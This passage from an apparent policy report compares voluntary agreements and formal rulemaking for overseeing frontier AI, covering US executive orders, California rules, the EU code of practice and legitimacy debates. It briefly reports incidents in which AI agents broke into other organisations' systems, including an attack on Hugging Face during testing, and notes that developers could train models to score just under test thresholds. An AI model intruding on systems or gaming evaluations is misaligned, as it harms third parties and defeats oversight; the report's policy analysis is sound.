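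By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent and action is strong, and the rules clearly moved towards what business wanted. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the change. The board told staff on 4 April to narrow the draft, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT*, before the governor wrote later that month. One board member, Alastair Mactaggart, who had paid for much of the campaign that created the agency, had objected to the breadth of the rules from early on. An elected governor may also disagree with a regulator for honest reasons.

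People also disagree about what the public interest required. The privacy group EPIC (2025) blamed "intense lobbying from Big Tech companies and others" for the weaker rules. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* warned that a company might have one person sign off on hundreds of automated decisions a day and call that human control. The final definition of human involvement should make this harder, if the agency enforces it. Industry did not get everything it wanted, and CalChamber said the final rules would cause "significant harm" to the state's economy.

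The result looks like industry influence on a rule that still does some good, which Carpenter and Moss would call weak capture at most. Outsiders can argue about it in this much detail because the California Privacy Protection Agency had to publish its drafts and answer comments. One commenter, for instance, supported removing the term "artificial intelligence", saying it made the rules confusing and too broad. The agency replied that it disagreed with the criticism but had removed the term to "further simplify implementation". Critics can see from this reply that the agency gave little reason for the change.

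### The order that Trump declined to sign

The White House invited AI company leaders to the Oval Office on Thursday 21 May 2026 to watch Trump sign the earlier version of the June order. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned the president that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", in the words of an official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein.

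Sacks reportedly warned that the voluntary review could become licensing in practice and help China catch up. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made similar calls, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that the push succeeded because they found allies among staff in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council who wanted AI to develop faster. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources.

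The order that Trump signed twelve days later had the shorter review window. The timing makes influence plausible, but Trump may not have needed much persuading. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the order was delayed mainly because the president "just hates regulation". Trump told reporters that parts of the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

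Industry was also divided. OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor, while Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that compete with it. It is therefore too simple to say that industry captured the order. A few people with influence over the president defeated both the officials who had worked on it for months and at least one large company.

Critics of industry also had some access. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing compulsory, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. But nobody had to respond to their arguments, whereas an agency that ignored a serious comment in a rulemaking would risk losing in court.

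Stan cites reports that Zuckerberg pitched the September accord at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, before drafting it. Four months after he reportedly helped to stop a government review, Zuckerberg had written an accord that didn't include one. The accord does require outside auditors, which places some obligation on the companies. But a smaller developer or a consumer group would have found it hard to make a rival proposal at that dinner.

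### Who helped to write the EU code?

The EU's code of practice falls between a White House agreement and a public rulemaking. All participants could comment on successive drafts, but the companies that make general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts leading the work. The European Commission announced these workshops and justified them by saying that the companies would have to apply the code.

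In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that workshops with the drafters gave model providers privileged access. Other participants attended large online meetings where they typed in questions and voted for each other's questions, so they had much less chance to argue with the drafters than companies did in the workshops.

Critics could point to a change in how the drafts treated large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft listed it among the risks that providers of the most capable models had to assess. The third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for them to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested.

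Providers had better access, and this change made their work easier, but that does not prove that the workshops caused the change. The drafters may have wanted to concentrate on dangers specific to the most powerful models. Meta still refused to sign the final code, so the providers evidently did not write it to suit themselves. Critics could at least see from the published drafts what had changed.

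### Who gets in, and what can the losers do?

| | US rulemaking | EU code | White House agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Anyone can comment, but industry dominates the early meetings | Over 1,000 participants; extra workshops for model providers | Whoever officials or the president choose to hear |
| What record remains | Proposal, comments, answers and final rule; patchy notes of early meetings | Successive public drafts | Some signed texts and press reports; nothing official from private calls |
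| What the losers can do | Ask the agency to reconsider, or sue | Companies can decline to sign; others can lobby the Commission or go to the press | Companies can stay out; others can lobby or go to the press |

Most of the statistical evidence of business influence comes from rulemaking, partly because rulemaking leaves a public record. Nobody could repeat Wagner and colleagues' count for the August framework, because the public has neither the text nor a list of meetings. A lack of studies showing capture there would therefore be very weak evidence that it had not happened.

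Capture also takes more effort in a rulemaking. California's businesses needed years of comments and political pressure to narrow the state's rules, and many will still have new duties from 2027, whereas Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg needed a few phone calls. A company that wants to change a rule must usually make an argument its opponents can read, while a caller to the White House can tell the president one thing and the public another.

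The right to sue is less useful to the public than it sounds. A group needs money, lawyers and a member harmed by the rule, and even a win often just sends the rule back to the same agency. But companies and officials both know that somebody might sue. Wagner and colleagues found petitions or lawsuits over 20 of the air rules. Industry took part in 16 of these and public interest groups in 11, a far more even balance than at any earlier stage.

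An agreement is easier for industry to capture than a formal rule if a few companies have good access to the people in charge, as they do in the United States in 2026. But elsewhere, a well-staffed agency that negotiated an agreement in public might resist industry better than a weak agency that had to write a long technical rule under a tight deadline.

### When officials turn on a company

Mehta describes the opposite danger, that the regulator could abuse its power over companies. Officials who receive companies' secrets and control access to important customers could punish a developer that had fallen out of political favour, demand help with intelligence work, or use safety reports to watch what a company is building.

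The June order gives officials some ways to do this. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) advises companies that taking part may let them help shape the networks of trusted partners. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the government's role in choosing those partners also lets it favour some companies over others. A bank that officials leave off the list could face new cyberattacks with weaker defences than its rivals. The export controls on Anthropic show how quickly officials can act against a single developer, whatever their motive.

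Rulemaking gives companies some protection, because a rule normally applies to every company in the same position and the agency must give reasons for it. The protection is weaker when officials decide whom to investigate. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA claimed that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had privately offered to go easy on an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue, holding that a regulator may not use threats to suppress speech indirectly. An appeals court later ruled that the official was immune from the claim. The same department will house New York's new AI office.

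Some safeguards against one danger make the other worse. Mehta recommends judicial review as a protection against vindictive officials, but lawsuits are also one of the main tools of legal capture. Giving officials more freedom to act would make them harder to sue, but it would also give companies more reason to fear them. Mehta also recommends disclosing private meetings, which has fewer drawbacks. A public log of dates, names and subjects would help outsiders spot both a company that gets unusual access and an official who keeps summoning the same company.

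## What makes each process legitimate?

A log of private meetings would help outsiders spot capture, but people can also reject a decision made without it. Political scientists sort the possible reasons into three groups. Fritz Scharpf, who studied the European Union, argued that a decision has input legitimacy if it comes from people who answer to voters, and output legitimacy if it works well for the public. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-making procedure is fair, competent and open.

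Schmidt argued that input and output legitimacy can partly make up for each other. Many people accept an unelected central bank, for example, as long as prices stay stable. A good procedure can't make up for bad results in the same way, but a secretive or corrupt one can damage both kinds of legitimacy, because people start to doubt that their vote mattered or that the results are as good as officials claim.

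Suppose a criminal uses a new model from Alder, the imagined developer, to attack a hospital, and the hospital's director asks why officials didn't object to the model. If a federal rule governed the review, officials could point to a statute, a published procedure and their answers to public comments. Under an agreement, they could say that an elected president approved the terms and that government experts did the testing. Either review might have been good or bad at finding dangers, so the director would have to judge that separately.

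The agreement does fairly well on input legitimacy alone. The president won a national election, unlike the agency staff who write rules. But a rule also rests on a statute passed by Congress, which includes members of the opposition. Voters can punish a president for a deal only if they know what is in it. Since Trump cannot run for president again, they would have to punish his party instead.

### The secrecy of the August framework

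The August framework's main weakness is its procedure. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete, and the next day Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials would share the details only with participating companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent in edits to a draft, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without a briefing had to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not read. The text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

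Five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to the administration on the day of the announcement. In the letter, published as Senator Schiff's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they accepted that the government may need to restrict dangerous models. Their complaint was that nobody could tell when it would do so. They asked for:

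- the public standards for deciding that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability;
- the legal authority for any restriction, and the officials responsible for it;
- a way for companies to present evidence and appeal, with time limits for decisions;
- the records officials keep when they informally tell a company to change a model, including when they raise the prospect of export controls.

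The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They also argued that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework". They wrote that customers who fear losing access to American models without warning may choose Chinese ones, and one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. The general worry is sensible, though the share price could have doubled for other reasons.

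ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to lead, called for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details to be made public. The 28 groups that signed it accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions. They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, and not all of them had the obvious motive to criticise the White House that opposition senators have. By 6 October, two Democratic senators were asking how far industry had influenced the text, Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

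### The government's reasons

At first the White House gave almost no reason for not publishing the framework. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold but does not say the framework itself is secret. When Axios raised this, an official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

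A lawsuit produced a fuller answer. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of these records, in which the framework appears to be a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

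The government relied on four exemptions. The first protects national security, and officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage". But this exemption applies only to classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps someone classified the document later, or the official was speaking loosely. The second is based on a 2015 law that protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. That law seems to fit a company's report of a software flaw better than it fits terms the government wrote itself.

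The third exemption covers confidential business information. The government has a good argument here, because it says the lists of trusted partners came from companies' own customer lists. The fourth covers legal advice, presidential communications and internal deliberation. The privilege for deliberation exists because officials need to argue frankly before they decide, but courts generally don't let an agency use it to hide a policy it has adopted. The protection for presidential communications is broader and may be harder to overcome.

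### What could officials publish safely?

Some details would help an attacker or let a developer cheat. Others would mainly help people outside the process judge it.

| Part of the review | Risk of publishing it | What officials could release |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and exact threshold | High: developers could train models to score just under it, and attackers could see what testers miss | The kinds of hacking ability they test |
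| Software flaws that a model finds | High until a patch is out | A description after most users have installed the patch |
| Trusted partners | Moderate: thieves would know whom to target for early access, and rivals would learn a company's customers | The selection criteria and the number of partners |
| Test results | Low for a summary, higher for working attacks | A summary once the model is public |
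| Legal authority, responsible officials, deadlines and appeals | Very low | All of it |

In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published a report on their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology and hacking among other subjects. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out Trump's order, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A pause during a reorganisation is understandable, but a permanent one would leave the public unable to judge whether reviews were done carefully.

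### Rating agreements and rules on six dimensions

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to compare the legitimacy of AI oversight arrangements. Rost assessed six arrangements using the same six questions from political theory and rated each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. The table shows the four arrangements most relevant here. "Voluntary commitments" covers the 2023 White House promises, the Seoul promises and the companies' own safety frameworks.

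| What Rost asked | Voluntary commitments | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act | FDA rules for AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: do those in charge give public reasons that the people affected could accept? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: must they explain themselves to an independent body that can impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
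| Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
| Non-domination: can affected people effectively contest decisions? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: do decisions happen at the right level, such as state or national? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: does oversight survive if one part breaks down? | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

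Voluntary commitments failed on legitimacy because nobody had democratically authorised them, and because companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. The EU's AI Act did better, but its legitimacy was still "strained". Rost says it has the strongest democratic authorisation of the six, but objects that it leaves private standards bodies to turn principles such as fairness into technical specifications.

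There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these ratings. Rost designed the framework, was the only person to apply it, and admits that another analyst could reach different conclusions. The evidence also does not always fit the question. The legitimacy question concerns public reasons, but much of the evidence for "failing" concerns who authorised the commitments. On corrigibility, the British institute fails because it can't compel a company to act. Voluntary commitments do better because companies can correct themselves, even though Rost's question was about outside control.

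Grouping the commitments together also hides differences between them. An elected administration negotiated and published the White House promises, while a company can rewrite its own framework alone. Rost also doesn't separately rate how much harm each arrangement prevents, so output legitimacy is largely missing. "Failing" seems fair for the company frameworks but a little harsh for the White House promises. An elected president backs the August framework, but it would probably do badly on Rost's legitimacy question because people can't assess reasons they aren't allowed to read.

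### In defence of agreements

A company that has agreed to a review has less cause to complain about it than one that a regulator forced into it. Consent is a respectable basis for authority, and most private contracts rest on it alone. But consent counts for less when a company can't safely refuse, and it covers only the company, not people like the hospital director, who never agreed to anything. In a second coalition letter, ARI (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

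Speed can also add to legitimacy. If a model can break into hospital networks today, few patients would want officials to spend a year on a proper rulemaking. Most people accept that a government must sometimes act first and explain later, but that excuse holds only if officials eventually do explain. The June emergency does not obviously justify keeping a standing procedure secret in December.

Voters can't settle by majority how many attempts a model should get at a hacking test. Leaving this to experts makes sense if they are free to report bad news. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November, describes a White House request that CAISI officials report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence. Closer contact with the White House makes the testers more answerable to an elected president,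 but it could also make them reluctant to find a problem with a favoured company's model.

Democracies also run secret programmes that many citizens regard as legitimate. US intelligence agencies, for example, brief congressional committees on operations that the agencies can't discuss in public. This arrangement would suit the classified parts of a model review, because elected members of both parties could check them without revealing anything to attackers. Yet Warner, one of the five senators and the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, had to ask which officials made the decisions and under what law.

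### Where formal procedure falls short

Notice and comment is meant to give every citizen a say, but businesses write most of the comments on ordinary rules, because few people know that a proposal exists and fewer have time to answer a technical one. Famous proposals can attract too many comments instead. The Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million on its 2017 plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted over 7 million of the fakes. They may have changed little, since comments are not votes, but they make the procedure look less democratic.

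Judges can also undo what elected officials chose. In 1996, under President Clinton, the Food and Drug Administration issued a rule to restrict the sale of cigarettes to children, after receiving more than 700,000 submissions. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2000 by five votes to four, because it concluded that Congress had not given the agency authority over tobacco. Congress did not grant that authority until 2009, so the country went nine years without a rule that an elected president had wanted. Supporters of the decision can say that the Court protected Congress's choice from an agency that had exceeded its authority.

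A clear new statute would make the same outcome much less likely for an AI rule. A rule based on such a statute would also have more input legitimacy than an agreement or a rule based on an inventive reading of the Defense Production Act.

### Who can go to court?

A company that must pay for compulsory tests can usually challenge the rule requiring them in court, but someone who thinks the tests are too weak will find it harder to do so. The consumer group Public Citizen argued that a federal rule on tyre-pressure warnings was too lax, but an appeals court dismissed the case in 2008 because the group had not shown that the rule substantially increased its members' risk of injury. The risk of an AI catastrophe would be even harder to measure.

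Agreements give outsiders even fewer legal options. Nobody can enforce a promise as a contract if it isn't legally binding. Even when a contract is binding, people who didn't sign it usually can't sue unless the parties meant to give them that right, and American courts generally presume that a government contract gives ordinary citizens no such right. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the federal government that capped their prices for certain clinics. A county that ran some of these clinics sued over alleged overcharging, and the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit. The Court reasoned partly that the agreements only repeated duties in a statute, which Congress had left the government to enforce.

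A smaller developer shut out of the August framework might instead sue the agencies that run it. It would have to show that they had taken a final decision with legal consequences, and the government could reply that a voluntary framework has none. Protect Democracy argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the whole process lacks legal authority. Officials need little authority to ask a company to cooperate, so this argument depends on showing that they did more than ask. For now, the organisation's lawsuit concerns only access to documents. Anyone can bring such a case if the government refuses their request for documents, but winning it would not change the framework.

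Outsiders can also sue the companies under general law. In November 2026, four nonprofits asked a court to freeze frontier AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, according to *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026). All five had signed the September accord. The plaintiffs, who include Public Citizen, rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the technology, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

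California's unfair competition law makes it easier for organisations to sue than the federal rule that defeated Public Citizen in 2008. A private plaintiff must have lost money or property, but in 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The nonprofits may therefore get a hearing if they are in state court. Winning would be much harder, because the judge would have to weigh the dangers of frontier AI and then halt much of an industry. Many judges would leave that decision to a legislature, and a freeze that no elected body had voted for would have its own legitimacy problem.

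### What does the public want?

Americans generally favour safety rules for AI, but the size of the majority depends on the question. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults. Eighty per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72% picked independent experts, more than picked the government or the companies. The question about rules combines safety with data security, which is popular in its own right, and does not cover compulsory tests before release.

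Two polls on SB 1047, the California bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closer to that subject. A poll for the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. CalChamber, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. Its question described a new state agency and potentially billions of dollars in fines for small start-ups, although the bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train.

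People evidently like the idea of compulsory testing, but an unflattering account of who would run it and who would pay can put many of them off. Pollsters could fairly ask people about the September accord, since its text is public. To ask about the August framework, pollsters would have to describe terms they have not seen.

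## Can agreements and rules be combined?

A law can set a duty that no company may refuse, and an agreement can fill in details that need frequent changes. The EU regulates general-purpose AI models this way, through its code of practice. American agencies tried a different combination in the 1980s and 1990s, when they invited companies and campaigners to help write binding rules.

### How the EU's code works

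The duties come from the AI Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act leaves open how providers should do most of this. The code explains how in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only providers of the most advanced models need the safety and security chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

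Companies could not escape the duties by stalling the code. The Act called for the code by 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August. The experts published it on 10 July, ten weeks late but before the August deadline.

A company that signs the code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office then mainly checks whether the company follows the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that declines to sign has to report its own measures and show how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it is doing. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that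 signatories could expect smaller fines.

Signatories may withdraw from the code at any time, but the Act still applies to them. If Alder, the imagined developer, left the code, it would still have to evaluate its models under Article 55 and would have to find another way to prove that it had.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation has some truth, since companies that refuse face extra scrutiny, though Meta refused anyway.

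The code is less flexible than an American oversight agreement. The AI Office has promised to review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Each signatory will then decide whether to sign the new text. Two years is a long time when companies release about two frontier models a month. The AI Office can issue guidance between reviews, and it chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to apply the code consistently.

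### The first four months of enforcement

For a year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. The AI Office worked cooperatively with providers and treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported. The higher figure applies, so a company with €5 billion in turnover could be fined €150 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

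On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies had received one by 1 September (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also got questions about Article 55.

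OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. A combined system should work this way, with officials accepting what a company offers and having the legal power to ask for more if it isn't enough. The California attorney general needed an investigation and a subpoena to ask OpenAI similar questions.

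Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely reason is that the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns against crediting the law too much for this, because the duty to report has important limits.

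The Commission may also be short of testers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request.

### Negotiating the rule itself

In US negotiated rulemaking, the people a rule would affect draft the proposal together. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, an agency sets up a committee, normally of no more than 25 people, and sits on it with representatives of companies, campaigners, states and other interests. It announces the committee in the Federal Register, and anyone who thinks their interests are not represented can apply to join. If the members reach consensus, which means unanimity unless they agree on another definition, the agency normally publishes their draft as its proposed rule. The draft then goes through notice and comment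 like any other, and the agency can still change it.

Supporters hoped that settling arguments early would save time and prevent lawsuits. In 1997, Cary Coglianese found little evidence that it did either. At the EPA, which had used negotiation more than any other agency, twelve negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, against about 3 years for the agency's rules in general. Opponents challenged six of the twelve in court, compared with about a quarter of all the EPA's significant rules. Officials had long believed that the figure for significant rules was 80%, so they overestimated how many lawsuits negotiation could prevent.

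In 2000 Philip Harter, a lawyer and mediator who had helped to invent the method, replied that Coglianese had counted delays unrelated to the negotiations. Harter estimated that negotiation saved about a third of the usual time, and considered most of the lawsuits minor or about matters the committees had not settled. With only twelve rules, a few such judgments change the result a lot. Agencies had also chosen which rules to negotiate, presumably those where agreement looked possible, so even a real difference in speed might not be due to negotiation.

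The law professor Jody Freeman and the political scientist Laura Langbein shifted the debate from speed to quality. They used interviews with about 150 participants in eight negotiated and six conventional EPA rulemakings. Participants in the negotiated ones rated both the process and the final rule more highly, and said they had learned more. Freeman and Langbein called this a legitimacy benefit. The benefit is real, but the interviews covered only people who took part in the rulemakings. People who have spent months on a compromise may judge it kindly, and their satisfaction can't show whether the rule protects anyone else.

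A committee's agreement may not hold, either. In 1991 oil companies, environmental groups and others agreed on terms for cleaner gasoline. Ethanol producers then lobbied for better terms, and the EPA added a requirement that favoured them. In 1995 the oil industry persuaded a court to strike down that requirement. In another case, an Education Department official promised companies that handled student loans that the department would follow the committee's consensus unless it had a compelling reason not to. The department then dropped a limit on the companies' liability, and in 1996 an appeals court refused to hold it to the promise. Judge Richard Posner thought the promise sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated".

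Frontier AI suits this method in one way, because there are few enough leading developers for all of them to negotiate together. But requiring unanimity would give each of them a veto. Meta would not sign the EU code even though most of its competitors did, and it would have had more power to weaken the code if the experts had needed its consent. Negotiation therefore seems more useful for choosing tests than for deciding whether companies must take them. An agency that wanted developers' advice could also keep the committee without requiring unanimity.

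### When do voluntary terms become law?

Lawmakers can also start with an agreement and make it binding later. The Federation of American Scientists argues that soft law is a good place to start but that it becomes binding only if officials have some way to enforce it. It compares two earlier American attempts.

NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, after an order from President Obama. Federal agencies already had officials responsible for security and inspectors who audited it every year. In 2016 the government rearranged the audit questions to match the framework, which required no new law or staff. In 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to use the framework, and those that used it poorly risked trouble with their technology budgets. Contractors began to follow it too. Ohio, Utah and some other states later gave companies that followed recognised standards of this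 kind a legal defence against data breach lawsuits.

Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights began in a similar way in 2012, as a voluntary code based on seven rights. The administration drafted a bill in 2015 to let the Federal Trade Commission enforce it. Industry thought the draft was too strict, privacy groups thought it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the different outcomes to how much control the White House had. It could direct agencies and choose contractors, but it had no such control over companies that collected people's data.

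This comparison is useful, but it makes the cybersecurity framework look more binding than it is. The framework became compulsory for the government but remains voluntary for most private infrastructure. Federal buyers of AI could also require a CAISI test, which would give most large developers a good reason to agree to one. But these buyers could not stop a developer from releasing an untested model to everyone else.

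Mandatory review of all frontier models is therefore closer to the privacy bill, and has fared much the same so far. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the September accord, opponents blocked a Senate bill for mandatory reviews, apparently this one. A five-day-old bill can usually pass the Senate only if no member objects, so its failure is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone.

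The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has not become law either. In August, the Center for American Progress described it and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to deal with the risks of frontier models and the president's power over them. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

States have been faster to turn voluntary practices into law, and their laws don't fit the theory so neatly. California made safety frameworks compulsory in 2026, although it was neither the developers' main customer nor in charge of their budgets. The leading companies already published such frameworks, so they could hardly call the requirement impossible to meet. This suggests that a government can make a widespread practice compulsory without relying on its buying power, at least when compliance costs little.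 Submitting every model for testing would cost developers more than publishing a document. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) goes further in its case for state action, arguing that states have a moral duty to protect people unless Congress acts.

### The case for staying voluntary

Some people would rather keep AI oversight voluntary. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes the September accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and "in many ways a positive step", but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. In May, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that no new law was needed for companies to give CAISI a few weeks with any model that had new capabilities. It also warned that any power to hold up models would become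 a political tool for whichever administration inherited it.

The American nuclear industry is probably the best precedent for serious self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. Its inspectors knew the work, and companies had a strong reason to listen because another accident anywhere could have shut down the whole industry. AI developers may be in a similar position after the incidents of summer 2026.

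But the nuclear institute was backed by a regulator. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then pressed the company's board to act, and the company's top managers left. The industry's inspectors had much more influence once the government had shown that it could close a plant.

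An accord might also make a law less likely, and companies may sign one partly for that reason. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in 2000. For example, if a testing law would be worth $100 million to the public and campaigners would have to spend $30 million to get it passed, the net gain would be $70 million. An accord worth slightly more than that would give campaigners good reason to stop. The public would be no worse off, and companies would avoid the stricter law. The bargain fails if companies let the accord lapse after the campaign disbands, so it matters whether they meet the December and January deadlines.

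### Is the voluntary scheme already a licence?

Opponents of licensing may have less to defend than they think, because something close to it may already exist. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but companies saw what happened to Anthropic in June, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Axios then wrote that the administration had given that model a "green light". Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) objects that the June order relies on broad executive discretion to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

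The two June cases support this argument well, and the emails about trusted partners, which the government later refused to release, add a little more support. They don't show that every developer now needs permission. Officials may have stepped in only when they were unusually worried about a model, and outsiders can't check how often that happens while the framework is secret. A real licence would at least have published criteria, and companies could appeal the decision.

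The Center for American Progress and the James Madison Institute disagree about most things, but both fear what a president could do with this power. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. The James Madison Institute would avoid the danger by not creating the power. The Center for American Progress thinks the president already has it, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn them. After June 2026, the Center's position seems more realistic, because officials who see a serious danger will probably look for some power to use, and a limited one would be safer than another strained interpretation of export law.

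### A worked design

Congress could adopt the EU's basic structure with shorter deadlines. For example, a statute could require large developers to submit each new frontier model to CAISI at least 30 days before giving anyone else outside the company access. The 30 days would start when the testers have a working model. If they hadn't finished by the end of that period, the developer could release the model anyway, so officials couldn't block it by being slow.

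If the tests find a danger defined in the statute, officials may hold the model for up to 30 more days. They must give written reasons, and an independent panel must review the hold within five days, as happens when the Federal Aviation Administration grounds an airline in an emergency. The same limits apply to any other power officials use to keep a model from American customers, including export controls. Fixed time limits and quick review would also help the government defend the hold in court if a developer argued that it restricted the developer's freedom of speech. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

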